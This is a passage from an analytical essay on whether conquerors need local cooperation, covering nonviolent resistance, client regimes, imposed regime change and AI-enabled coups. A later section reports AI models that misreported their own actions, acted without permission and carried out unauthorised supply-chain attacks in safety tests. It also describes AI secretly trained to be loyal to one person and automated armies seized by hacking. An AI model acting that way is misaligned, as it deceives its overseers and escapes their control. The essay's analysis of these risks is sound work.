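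They give two main reasons. More people will join a campaign that does not ask them to kill, and repression of unarmed people is more likely to backfire, because the regime loses support abroad and its own soldiers and officials change sides. In the Philippines in 1986, unarmed civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded the barracks of soldiers who had turned against President Ferdinand Marcos and shielded them from troops still loyal to him. Marcos went into exile within days.

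Nonviolent campaigns have had less of an advantage against foreign rule. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the first chapter of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, reports that they had only "a slight advantage" in ending occupations or winning self-determination. No nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did. Stephan and Chenoweth, citing the peace researcher Johan Galtung, suggest in a footnote that this may be because resisters have less leverage over opponents who differ from them in language, religion and culture. Filipino soldiers might have had relatives among the protesters, which is almost certainly not true of an occupying army's soldiers.

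East Timor shows how a movement can get around this problem. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its campaign against the guerrillas had killed nearly a third of the population. From 1988 a network of activists organised protests in East Timor, in Indonesia and abroad. In 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred unarmed protesters in Dili, and a British cameraman filmed the killings. Indonesia's president, Suharto, fell in 1998 during an economic crisis and a mass uprising. The following year, almost 80 percent of East Timorese voters chose independence. Indonesian-backed militias then devastated the territory before an Australian-led force arrived.

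Chenoweth and Stephan credit nonviolent resistance with the victory in East Timor. But Indonesia left because the movement changed what Indonesians and foreign governments were willing to support, not because Indonesia could no longer get the East Timorese to work for it. A conqueror with a loyal public at home and nothing to fear from other states would be much less vulnerable to such pressure.

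Cases like this are also difficult to code. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its full stated aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that rule, the Greek resistance to the Nazis was not a full success, even though the Germans left. In East Timor, coders have to decide how much credit to give the protesters, the economic crisis, the guerrillas who kept their weapons to the end, and the Australians.

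The two lists of campaigns also come from different sources. The violent campaigns come mainly from databases of wars and insurgencies, one of which includes only conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths. The nonviolent ones come from books about nonviolent conflict and from experts in the field, who are more likely to remember a large movement than one the police broke up in its first week. Campaigns with significant violence do not count as nonviolent, so a peaceful movement that took up arms after a massacre may appear among the violent failures. Both practices probably make nonviolence look more effective than it is.

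Stephan and Chenoweth say their result holds after accounting for the type of regime, its capabilities and its use of repression. That does not settle whether nonviolence draws large crowds or whether people choose nonviolence where large crowds are already likely. The data also cover only organised campaigns, so they cannot show how often a ruler prevented one from forming. The data are therefore better evidence about how to resist than about how often conquerors keep control.

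Success has also become rarer. About 70 percent of major nonviolent movements succeeded in the 1990s, but only about 30 percent did between 2010 and 2017, according to Chenoweth's figures in Sojourners' *Why Today's Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful*. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* column gives her estimate that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Nonviolent movements therefore remained more successful than violent ones, but rulers became better at surviving both. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline partly to savvier governments and partly to changes in the movements' structure and capabilities.

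## Ruling through client governments instead of occupying

A conqueror who cannot win the cooperation of millions of people may not need most of it. He can find or install a local government, make its leaders do as he asks, and leave them to collect taxes and keep order. He then has to control a few hundred people instead of a whole society. People who favour this method would say the Americans went wrong in Iraq by trying to govern it themselves.

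### Britain's informal empire

Nineteenth-century Britain is the standard example. In *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, Gallagher and Robinson (1953) compared studying only Britain's colonies to judging an iceberg by the part above water. They argued that British governments controlled other countries informally where they could, and annexed territory only where informal methods failed to protect trade or strategic routes. By 1880, no more than a sixth of the credit Britain had built up abroad since 1815 was in its formal empire.

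Force often came before local cooperation. During the Napoleonic Wars the British navy carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil, and in 1810 Britain's representative there extracted a treaty that set lower duties on British imports than on Portuguese ones. Once Argentina and Brazil depended on foreign trade, people who profited from it worked in local politics to keep conditions favourable, and Britain seldom had to intervene. In the earlier inequality, c was negative for these people because they gained by doing what Britain wanted.

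Latin America is weaker evidence for the power of force than it first appears. When Argentina's ruler, General Rosas, would not cooperate, Britain intervened repeatedly in the 1840s to restore trade. Gallagher and Robinson themselves attribute his fall more to the attraction of British trade than to those interventions. Attard notes in *Informal Empire* that historians have always disputed the term.

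Informal control failed where the local government was too strong or too weak. British investors hoped to turn the American Mid-West into a colonial economy, but American industrialists won tariffs against British goods. In Egypt, foreign loans had wrecked the state's finances by the 1870s, and Anglo-French control of its budget helped to provoke a revolt in 1881. Britain sent an expedition the next year, intending to restore the Khedive, Egypt's ruler, and then leave. But the expedition damaged the Egyptian state so badly that only British force could hold it together, and the prime minister, William Gladstone, concluded that "we are an Egyptian government."

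In *Hierarchy in International Relations*, the political scientist David Lake describes such relationships as bargains in which a dominant state supplies order, security and governance in return for compliance. In his view, a country can give up part of its sovereignty and keep the rest. In *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), he found that subordinate states spend significantly less of their national product on defence. He added in an interview excerpted in Millennium (2012) that they trade more with one another and more often join the dominant state's coalitions.

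Lake's measures of hierarchy include American bases, exchange-rate links and dependence on trade, which both willing and coerced allies have. In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) also describes the bargain as one with the subordinate country's citizens. A power that has just overthrown a government usually has a bargain only with the few people it put in office.

### The client problem

An outside power wants a client who can govern and will obey. A ruler with his own soldiers, revenue and supporters can govern, but he can also refuse orders because he would survive without the patron's help. Ramzan Kadyrov, who rules Chechnya for Moscow, has thousands of armed men of his own. A ruler who lacks such support finds it harder to refuse, but his enemies will overthrow him unless the patron keeps paying and fighting for him. Every unpopular order he carries out also loses him support at home,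 so a patron that demands a lot will tend to weaken its client.

Even a weak client has some room to refuse. Let d be the harm that a refusal does to the patron, and R the cost of replacing the client. If the patron can punish him only by removing him, it will do so only when

d > R

The client can therefore get away with any refusal that hurts the patron less than R, the burden of replacing him. Replacement requires removing the old ruler and establishing a new one who can govern. Military superiority makes removal easy but helps much less with establishing a successor.

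In 2013, the Afghan president Hamid Karzai refused to sign an agreement allowing American troops to stay after 2014, even though his government could not pay its soldiers without American money. The United States threatened to withdraw all its troops, but it waited for his successor, Ashraf Ghani, whose government signed in September 2014. A patron is in a stronger position if it can impose small penalties, such as withholding some money, because it does not have to choose between accepting a refusal and overthrowing the government.

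### What studies of imposed regime change found

The political scientist Alexander Downes studied 120 cases between 1816 and 2008 in which a foreign power changed another country's regime. In *Alexander B. Downes's Catastrophic Success* (2022), a short summary of his book, Downes writes that such a change more than doubles the probability of civil war there over the next ten years. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* reports that he found a third of these changes led to civil war within a decade.

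Downes gives two reasons. The first is that an invasion may scatter the defeated army, whose armed men then join an insurgency, as in Iraq. He calls the second "competing principals", where a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts. An imposed leader answers to both the foreign power and his own public, and either can bring him down. He risks a revolt if he pleases the foreign power and a quarrel with that power if he pleases his public.

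Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, asked whether regime change at least improves relations between the two states. Lindsey O'Rourke is a political scientist who has also studied covert operations. They compared pairs of states from 1816 to 2000 and counted militarised disputes, which range from threats to war, in the five or ten years after a change. The results of both studies depend on what the foreign power did:

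| Type of regime change | Civil war in the target country | Disputes with the foreign power |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a new leader only | More than three times as likely | More |
| Installs a new leader and new institutions | A smaller increase | No clear change |
| Restores the most recent leader | No effect | Fewer |

Hashimoto (2017), in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, a review of the 2016 article, accepts that regime change does not reliably improve relations but doubts that it harms them much. Where the article finds more conflict, the increase is only 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year, and many of the results change with the statistical method. The data include 95 successful overt regime changes but no failed ones. States also tend to overthrow governments they are already close to fighting, so some of the later disputes might have happened anyway.

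The civil war results have a similar problem. Penn Press' *Three Lessons from the History of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change* reports that the probability of imposed regime change rises by 112 percent if at least two of a leader's predecessors lost power through a coup, rebellion or other irregular removal in the previous ten years. Such countries are more likely to have a civil war whether or not foreigners intervene. Downes uses control variables to deal with these differences, but Ray, reviewing the book, thinks he should have chosen them more carefully.

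The number of disputes is also a poor measure of obedience, because a client may quietly ignore half his instructions without ever having a militarised dispute with his patron. How long imposed leaders last is more informative. Downes and O'Rourke report in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that opponents later remove nearly half of these leaders by force.

Covert methods avoid the cost of an invasion but usually fail. O'Rourke's study of American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989 includes 64 covert cases, more than 60 percent of which failed, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019). American support for armed dissidents toppled the target government only about a tenth of the time. Coups succeeded more often, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, though neither country was stable for long afterward.

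### The Soviet bloc

Downes and O'Rourke expected autocracies to have more success than democracies in helping a new leader survive, because an autocracy can impose a police state along with him. The Soviet Union did this across Eastern Europe.

The Soviet Union had the most trouble with Communist leaders who had support of their own. Josip Broz Tito had come to power in Yugoslavia at the head of a large partisan army, and Stalin could not dislodge him after they quarrelled in 1948. In Hungary, a popular uprising returned Imre Nagy to office in October 1956, and on 1 November he announced that the country was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Soviet troops crushed the revolution within days and installed János Kádár, who led Hungary for more than thirty years. In Poland that October, the party chose Władysław Gomułka against Moscow's wishes. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, flew to Warsaw and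 Soviet troops moved toward the city. But Gomułka promised to keep Poland in the alliance, and Khrushchev accepted him, which did Moscow less harm than a war with Poland would have.

Czechoslovakia in 1968 shows how hard it can be to find a successor. Soviet-led armies overran the country overnight, and the Czechoslovak army did not fight. Moscow had expected local hardliners to form a new government at once, but they could not gather enough support. The Kremlin had to negotiate with Alexander Dubček, the reforming party leader its troops had arrested, make him accept its terms and return him to office. The party did not replace him with the more obedient Gustáv Husák until April 1969.

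In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made clear that he would not send troops to save the client governments of Eastern Europe. By the end of the year, Communists had lost power in Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union still had several hundred thousand soldiers in East Germany and could have defeated any army in the region. Its clients had spent forty years building police forces and parties, but they had too little support to survive once people stopped expecting an invasion.

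### The fall of the Afghan republic

The Afghan republic depended even more heavily on its patron. Foreign donors paid for roughly three-quarters of its public spending, and American contractors maintained its aircraft. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban, the Islamist movement fighting the government, after talks that excluded the government. The agreement provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners held by the government. President Ashraf Ghani objected publicly but had released them by September.

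President Joe Biden announced in April 2021 that all American troops would leave. The contractors left too, and the Taliban took one provincial capital after another, often through deals with local commanders. Ghani fled on 15 August and the Taliban entered Kabul the same day, while American soldiers were still at the airport.

Many Afghans had been willing to fight for the republic, and more than 60,000 of its soldiers and police had died in the war. But the army relied on American air support, money and maintenance. Soldiers who expected the government to fall also had good reason to surrender before their neighbours did. The United States had enough leverage to make Ghani free his prisoners, but it had not built a government that could survive the American withdrawal.

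### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In Venezuela the United States tried to avoid this outcome by keeping a government that already worked. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized the president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug charges. Venezuela's air defences failed completely and its armed forces did not retaliate. President Donald Trump left the rest of Maduro's government in place. The previous autumn, Downes and O'Rourke had cited an estimate that a ground invasion would take at least 50,000 troops, and had warned that armed groups across the country might fight on.

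The opposition had a better claim to govern. Its candidate had won more than twice as many votes as Maduro in 2024, and most Venezuelans supported its leader, María Corina Machado. But Liptak, Holmes and Hansler of CNN report in *A clearer picture is emerging of what Trump meant* that Trump's advisers had already settled on Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, because they thought she could keep the country stable and protect American energy investments. Long War Journal's *US seizes more tankers, courts oil companies as post-Maduro Venezuela takes shape* adds that the CIA, in a classified report, considered officials of the old regime the most stable choice. Their colleagues controlled the army, the police and the *colectivos*, armed groups loyal to the ruling party. Machado might have needed American troops to protect her from all three.

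Washington chose a client who could govern, then used threats and money to make her obey. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, contacted Rodríguez within hours of the raid. He told her to cooperate or face strikes on government and military sites, according to Runrun.es' *Claves* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. Trump had ordered a blockade on sanctioned oil shipments in December, and American forces enforcing it had seized five tankers by 9 January. Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela. The next day Rubio said that it was running "the direction" the country would take.

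Rodríguez initially called the raid barbaric and insisted that Maduro was still head of state. Rubio said he would judge her government by what it did. In June, according to Europa Press' *Delcy Rodríguez ve la captura de Maduro como un "punto de inflexión"* (2026), she described the renewal of diplomatic relations with Washington as positive and the right path.

Control of the oil money gave Rubio a way to punish Rodríguez without another raid. By July the US Treasury was handling Venezuela's export revenue and releasing it gradually to Venezuelan banks, and Rubio could decide what the government spent it on. Rodríguez needed the money to pay public employees. The arrangement also helped her by protecting the revenue from creditors, to whom Venezuela owed an estimated $240 billion. The Times called Rubio Venezuela's de facto viceroy and compared him to Bremer in Baghdad. Bremer had an occupying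 army, but he was trying to make a whole society accept new institutions, while Rubio mostly needed decisions from a small group of officials.

By mid-November 2026, Venezuela's government had made large concessions. It had signed oil and gas deals with a range of companies, with Washington's support (Reuters, *Rubio speaks to Venezuelan minister about reforms that lay groundwork for elections*). In October it agreed with some opposition groups on a plan to reform the electoral system (Lee, 2026, *Rubio meets Venezuelan counterpart as US presses for progress on election preparations*). The plan would renew the supreme court and the electoral council. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency permanently vacant, starting a six-month period for calling elections, according to 14ymedio's *Rubio sitúa las elecciones en Venezuela "idealmente" en 2027*.

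Venezuela's leader had not set a date for the vote. Asked whether she would stand, she first said she had never wished to take part in elections, then said she did not know (Mann, 2026, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*). Machado returned to the country in October, but her party had no place in the talks. Rubio was still asking for reform of the security forces and did not yet have the agreement he wanted on an American military presence.

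It is hard to tell how much of this was defiance. Washington backed the talks that left Machado's party out. The Rio Times' *Rubio Eyes Venezuela Election in 2027* (2026) reports that Rubio said elections would "ideally" take place in 2027 but gave no guarantee. Delay kept Rodríguez in office while American companies signed contracts, so both sides could accept it. A free election would be a much harder test of Rubio's control, because Rodríguez and the security chiefs could lose their power, and perhaps their freedom.

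The raid also achieved less than a list of concessions suggests, because Maduro had already offered major concessions in 2025. He had offered to open all existing and future oil and gold projects to American companies, redirect oil exports from China to the United States, and cut back contracts with Chinese, Iranian and Russian firms. The main gains since that offer are American control over the revenue and an agreement on political reform that Rodríguez has not yet fully carried out. The raid changed only the leader, which Downes considers the most dangerous kind of regime change. The army did not disintegrate, which removes one of his two causes of civil war, but ten months is a short time to judge by when his data cover ten years.

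Iran turned out differently, at least at first. The United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump urged Iranians to take over their government and said he should have a say in choosing Khamenei's successor, as he had in Venezuela. He said Khamenei's son Mojtaba would be unacceptable, but Iran's clerics chose Mojtaba in early March.

Downes and O'Rourke had explained the previous autumn why bombing seldom produces a friendly government. Armies are unlikely to stage a coup while fighting a foreign enemy, and civilians find it hard to organise under bombardment. In Venezuela, Washington had a deputy willing to bargain and a hold on the government's income. In Iran, the attackers could kill the leader but had no comparable hold on the people who chose his replacement.

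### What AI could do for a patron

A patron could use AI to check a client government's accounts, messages and orders for signs that officials were ignoring its instructions. This would help it catch hidden disobedience but would do little about open refusal. The Americans knew what Karzai had refused to sign, and Nagy announced Hungary's departure from the Warsaw Pact on the radio. Close monitoring might also weaken support for a client government if its people learned that foreigners were reading everything it signed.

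Dependence on AI services would probably matter more. If a country's tax office, hospitals and police ran on another state's AI systems, that state could slow or withdraw one service at a time, much as Rubio could hold up Venezuela's oil money. The threat would be weaker if a rival could supply the same services, which is less likely when one state has a large lead in AI. It would also be weaker if the client was already close to collapse. The departure of the contractors who serviced Afghanistan's aircraft helped bring down a government that Washington wanted to keep.

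AI policing might also let a client government with very little support stay in power without foreign troops, so one like the Afghan republic would need rescuing less often. But, like Tito, its ruler would then have his own force to protect him if he refused the patron's orders. The patron could prevent this by keeping the ability to switch the system off, but only until the client's engineers could run it without help.

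## The view that AI would make cooperation unnecessary

A client government with an AI police force might no longer need its own people's support. Some writers on AI think the same could become true of any ruler. They agree with La Boétie, Arendt and Sharp that rulers have always needed other people, but they expect AI to end that need.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the argument most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They observe that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Advanced AI systems that obey one person or a small group could replace all of these people. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him to power.

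The argument made by Davidson and his co-authors concerns AI far more capable than today's. These systems would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and public administration, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual labourers. They estimate that if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, a leading company could run between one million and 10 billion copies of such a system by 2030.

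In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back after widespread dissatisfaction. The officers needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function. Davidson thinks that with powerful enough AI, they might have replaced the people who refused.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how soldiers and police restrain a government. If it does too much harm to them, or to the part of the population they come from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, as Arendt feared robot soldiers would.

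### From a coup to a conquest

Davidson and his co-authors write about people who seize power in their own country. A coup leader takes over a working state, with its courts, tax registers and payroll, and he speaks the local language. He can also win largely by changing what people expect. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Davidson thinks that 10 percent of an automated army might be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent did nothing.

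A foreign ruler has to do much more. He has to move his machines to where people live and keep them powered and repaired among a population that may sabotage them. His systems have to understand the local languages well enough to tell a threat from a joke. He may also have no working institutions to take over. Germany could use the French finance ministry, but people looted Iraq's ministries before the Americans could use them.

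Replacing soldiers with robots would also remove less of a restraint abroad than at home, since soldiers who would refuse to fire on their compatriots may be willing to fire on foreigners. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a safeguard that would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens but allow their use in other countries, so it would not protect a conquered population.

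The same report argues that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually give its leaders control of the whole world. It says that country might come to dominate by stopping others from developing powerful AI, inventing weapons as important as nuclear ones, outgrowing every other economy or capturing solar energy in space. The first would be denial, and the rest are ways of gaining superiority. None of them explains how the winner would collect taxes in a foreign city or get its courts to work. To do that, the winner would have to replace the people earlier conquerors relied on.

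### Soldiers, officials, informants and workers

A conqueror might be able to replace some of these people long before the others:

- Soldiers and police: machines would have to search houses, control crowds and arrest one person without killing the people around him.
- Officials: AI would have to assess taxes, settle disputes and allocate supplies, using incomplete records and statements from people with reasons to lie.
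- Informants: the ruler would have to find out who did what without any help from the neighbours. Cameras and phones record a great deal, but he would also need to know which of two cousins with the same name hid the rifle.
- Workers: robots would have to mine, harvest, drive and repair things in places that nobody built for them, and do it cheaply enough to make the conquest worthwhile.

Anyone the conqueror cannot replace keeps some leverage. If robots can dig, the conqueror can largely ignore a miners' strike, but not a strike by the only people who can repair the robots.

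How much a stronger power has to automate depends on what it wants. To stop a country building a weapon, it needs to find the work and halt it, which it can do without the help of local clerks and farmers. If it wants to transform a society, no amount of automation would be enough. Machines could have counted Iraq's votes and staffed its ministries, but Iraqis would still have had to accept the election results.

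### What more enforcement would do to a revolt

The earlier model of resistance shows why AI enforcement could matter so much. In it, a ruler who could punish 10,000 people a year could not deter 180,000 moderates once they had joined the 20,000 committed resisters.

Suppose AI lets the ruler punish 100,000 people a year. If 200,000 resist, each now has a 0.5 chance of a punishment whose severity is 10, and the expected punishment is

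0.5 × 10 = 5

That is far above the moderates' grievance of 1, so they go home and only the committed resisters remain. Turnout can no longer settle at 200,000, even if some outrage brings all 200,000 people out on the same day.

Any capacity above 20,000 would have been enough, so a tenfold rise leaves the ruler a wide margin for error. Suppose the country has 20 million people and the ruler's system often punishes the wrong ones. The deterrent for a moderate is then p − q, the extra risk he runs by resisting, which stays high enough if at least about 21 percent of those punished have really resisted. At that rate the ruler would punish almost 80,000 innocent people a year, and the model assumes that none of their relatives would become angrier.

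Robots also would not go home when the crowds grew, so a revolt could no longer feed on desertions by the police.

But extra enforcers would do little to stop people from deliberately working slowly. To keep the trains running, the ruler needs willing signalmen, much better monitoring, or machines that can do the job.

### When the conquered are no longer needed

Conquerors have usually wanted some of the conquered to work for them, which gave those people something to bargain with. Suppose a robot can do an hour's work in a mine at a cost of r. A local miner costs w in wages or food, and the guards and inspectors who keep him working cost e. The conqueror prefers the miner when

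w + e < r

The most he will pay the miner is therefore r − e. As robots get cheaper, the best deal the miners can get worsens, however well they organise. Once r is less than the cost of feeding and guarding the miners, he has no economic use for them.

Davidson and colleagues cite Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that large-scale production could bring this below $1. They add that robots need a lot of technical progress before they can match people at every task. At $18 an hour, robots would cost more than local labour in most countries, even if they worked equally well. At less than $1, they might cost no more than local labour in every place that needed many guards.

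Automation might give some workers more leverage before taking it away. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. If that happened in a conquered country, the ruler could perhaps ignore most of the population but would have to treat its electricians and repair crews well.

Automation could also make conquest more profitable. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that if labour's share of income shrank greatly, most income would go to the owners of capital and land. Brooks doubts that conquest is profitable partly because firms can easily move their investments. But a lithium deposit cannot be moved abroad, and a conqueror with his own machines could mine it without any help from local people. In Schelling's terms, he could take by brute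 force what earlier conquerors had to extract by coercion. He would need little political control, because the local people would only have to keep away.

The need for labour has sometimes restrained even brutal conquerors. By February 1942, about 2 million of the 3.3 million Soviet soldiers Germany had captured had died, many of hunger. Germany treated the survivors somewhat better once it wanted them as workers, though many more died. A conqueror with enough robots would not have that reason to keep prisoners alive.

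Kulveit and his co-authors make a similar argument about governments and their own citizens. States have invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. The paper compares a state that lives on AI revenue to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and needs its people's taxes less.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a good deal of oil money on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens. A ruler who does not need people's taxes may still pay to keep them content. But the Gulf monarchs rely on human soldiers and officials and have to worry about revolts, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a ruler protected by machines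 would do.

A conqueror who has no use for people does not necessarily have a reason to hurt them. If machines made food very cheap, he could afford to feed them, and his own public might insist on it. The people in most danger would be those living on land he wanted, because he could remove them without losing anything he needed.

### Whether the machines would obey

A ruler who replaces people with machines becomes dependent on them. The machines might go beyond his orders, an enemy might hack them, or their makers might have secretly designed them to serve someone else.

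AI companies already have trouble getting their systems to do only what they are told. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

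Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from being lazy when a task became difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Rulers face the same trade-off with a human police chief, who must use his initiative but may then exceed his orders. A robot policeman with Astra's faults might raise q by punishing people who had obeyed, and then give the ruler a false account of what it had done.

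The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found related problems in GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of simulated test runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked even when explicitly told that anything not listed was off limits. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it could tell that the targets were simulated.

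OpenAI may be able to fix these faults. In September it paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. By 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, it had resumed training with the models' internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The models are also software agents, and nobody has run comparable tests on robot police. But both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra were more capable than the models before them and worse at staying within their limits, so a ruler cannot assume that more capable AI will be more obedient. However, a ruler who does not mind punishing innocent people might accept faults that OpenAI would not.

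Hackers could turn the ruler's automated army against him. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of such an army, while other kinds of attack can only disable it. Davidson and his co-authors add that many machines could share the same weaknesses, especially if most were designed by one developer's AI.

In the example above, the ruler could lose half his capacity to punish 100,000 people a year and still prevent the larger revolt. But if an attack disabled more than 98 percent of that capacity for long enough, he could punish fewer than 2,000, and the committed resisters would be enough to bring the moderates into the revolt. Thousands of identical machines might all stop working at once, which human police seldom do.

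A ruler with robot guards would also have reason to fear the engineers who built them, as La Boétie's emperors had reason to fear their archers. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until armies were using robots that would obey the company head in a crisis. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to do this secretly to a prominent AI system, but they expected it to become easier as AI took over AI development.

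The report recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, requiring more than one person to approve important orders, and fitting a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgment. These precautions would protect a ruler from having his military AI hijacked, but would also give other people the power to stop him. Some writers want to preserve that power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control over nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience. It also predicts that competition will push armies to replace human operators.

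Most of the people who could stop the machines would be engineers, officers and officials in the conqueror's own country. The conquered could not pressure him by refusing to work. They would have to win over the people who ran the machines, much as the East Timorese won support in Indonesia and abroad, or hack the machines.

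## How military occupations have turned out since 1815

The evidence about occupation comes from armies that relied on people, because no conqueror has yet ruled a country with machines. Edelstein compiled the best-known list of cases. He checked what followed each war since 1815 in the Correlates of War data set, a standard list of wars, and then searched for occupations that had not followed a war. In 2004 he listed 24 cases he was willing to judge and four, including Iraq and Afghanistan, that he thought were too recent. His 2008 book used 26 cases.

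He left out the annexations, colonies, wartime conquests and Warsaw Pact countries mentioned earlier. He also left out United Nations occupations, which local people often welcome, and those in which an army merely held territory until someone paid an indemnity or settled the territory's future. Some cases are hard to classify. The list includes British rule in Iraq and Palestine under League of Nations mandates but omits French rule in Syria and Lebanon because France treated its mandates more like annexations.

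By his standard, an occupation succeeds if the occupier's interests are secure well after it leaves and the gains justify the money spent, the lives lost, the opportunities given up and the new enemies made. He counts the Philippines as a failure partly because American rule there antagonised Japan.

This standard measures something different from political control. Britain stayed in Egypt for 72 years, kept its rivals from controlling the Suez Canal, and tightened its own control when a more nationalist Khedive took office in 1892. The historian Niall Ferguson calls the occupation a success, but Edelstein calls it a failure because it lasted far longer and cost far more than British leaders had expected, strengthened Egyptian nationalism, and may not have been necessary to protect the canal.

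Edelstein counts seven of the 24 occupations as successes, four as mixed and 13 as failures. Six of the successes date from the end of the Second World War. They are Italy, West Germany, Japan, the Ryukyu Islands south of Japan, the western zones of Austria, and North Korea under the Soviet Union. The seventh is the allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat. Edelstein judges success from the occupier's point of view, so North Korea qualifies because it stayed in the communist bloc.

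### Why time works against occupiers

Edelstein thinks occupations usually fail because a stable, friendly government takes a long time to build, and the longer the occupier stays, the more the local population resents it and the more its own public wants the troops home. Even a small nationalist minority can make staying harder than the occupier will tolerate.

Occupiers in trouble can stay or leave, and they consider both options bad. By one count, British governments announced nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that they intended to leave Egypt, but Britain did not fully leave until 1954. The Americans left Cuba in 1902, after four years, but kept the right to return if there was unrest. This gave the Liberals who lost Cuba's 1905 elections a reason to cause unrest, and American troops returned in 1906.

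Three conditions can make both sides more patient. The population may feel it needs help, usually because war has wrecked the country. It may share the occupier's fear of an outside enemy, which also gives the occupier a reason to stay. And it may believe the occupier's promise to leave and hand power to an independent local government. In the earlier inequality, a believable promise lowers c, the cost of obeying, because people lose less by putting up with foreigners who will soon leave.

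It is hard for an occupier to make a promise to leave believable. An occupier in firm control can usually ignore its own deadline, and if people believe the deadline, the occupier's enemies can wait for it to pass. Edelstein prefers a gradual handover that depends on the population's good behaviour. As the Allies advanced north through Italy after 1943, they returned the south to Italian officials bit by bit, on condition that the population cooperated. Involving other countries may also make the promise more believable, since they are unlikely to want to share an empire. But they may disagree about the occupation's purpose, as Britain, France and the United States did in the Rhineland after 1918.

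| Edelstein's conditions | Occupations | Succeeded | Mixed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population wanted help | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Opinion on help was divided | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Population did not want help | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside threat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared threat | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Threat from groups inside the country | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Credible promise to leave | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
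| Partly credible promise | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No credible promise | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Overall, ambitious occupations did better than limited ones. Nine of the 17 that tried to remake a country's politics and economy succeeded at least partly, compared with two of the seven that only tried to stop it from becoming a threat. But eight of the 17 ambitious occupations date from the end of the Second World War. Of the other nine, none succeeded and two had mixed results, which is no better than the record of the limited ones. The overall figures are therefore not good evidence that remaking a country is easier than stopping it from becoming a threat.

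### Japan and Haiti

The United States occupied Japan for almost seven years, beginning with 450,000 troops, and Haiti for 19 years with about 2,000. Japan became a democracy and a close ally, but Haiti remained unstable and the occupation there achieved little.

American officials in Japan knew little of its language or culture, so they governed through the existing Japanese ministries. They excluded about 200,000 people from public office but kept the emperor as a symbol, which reduced opposition. The war had devastated Japan, but its people still knew how to run a modern economy. The country paid twice as much towards the occupation as it received in American aid.

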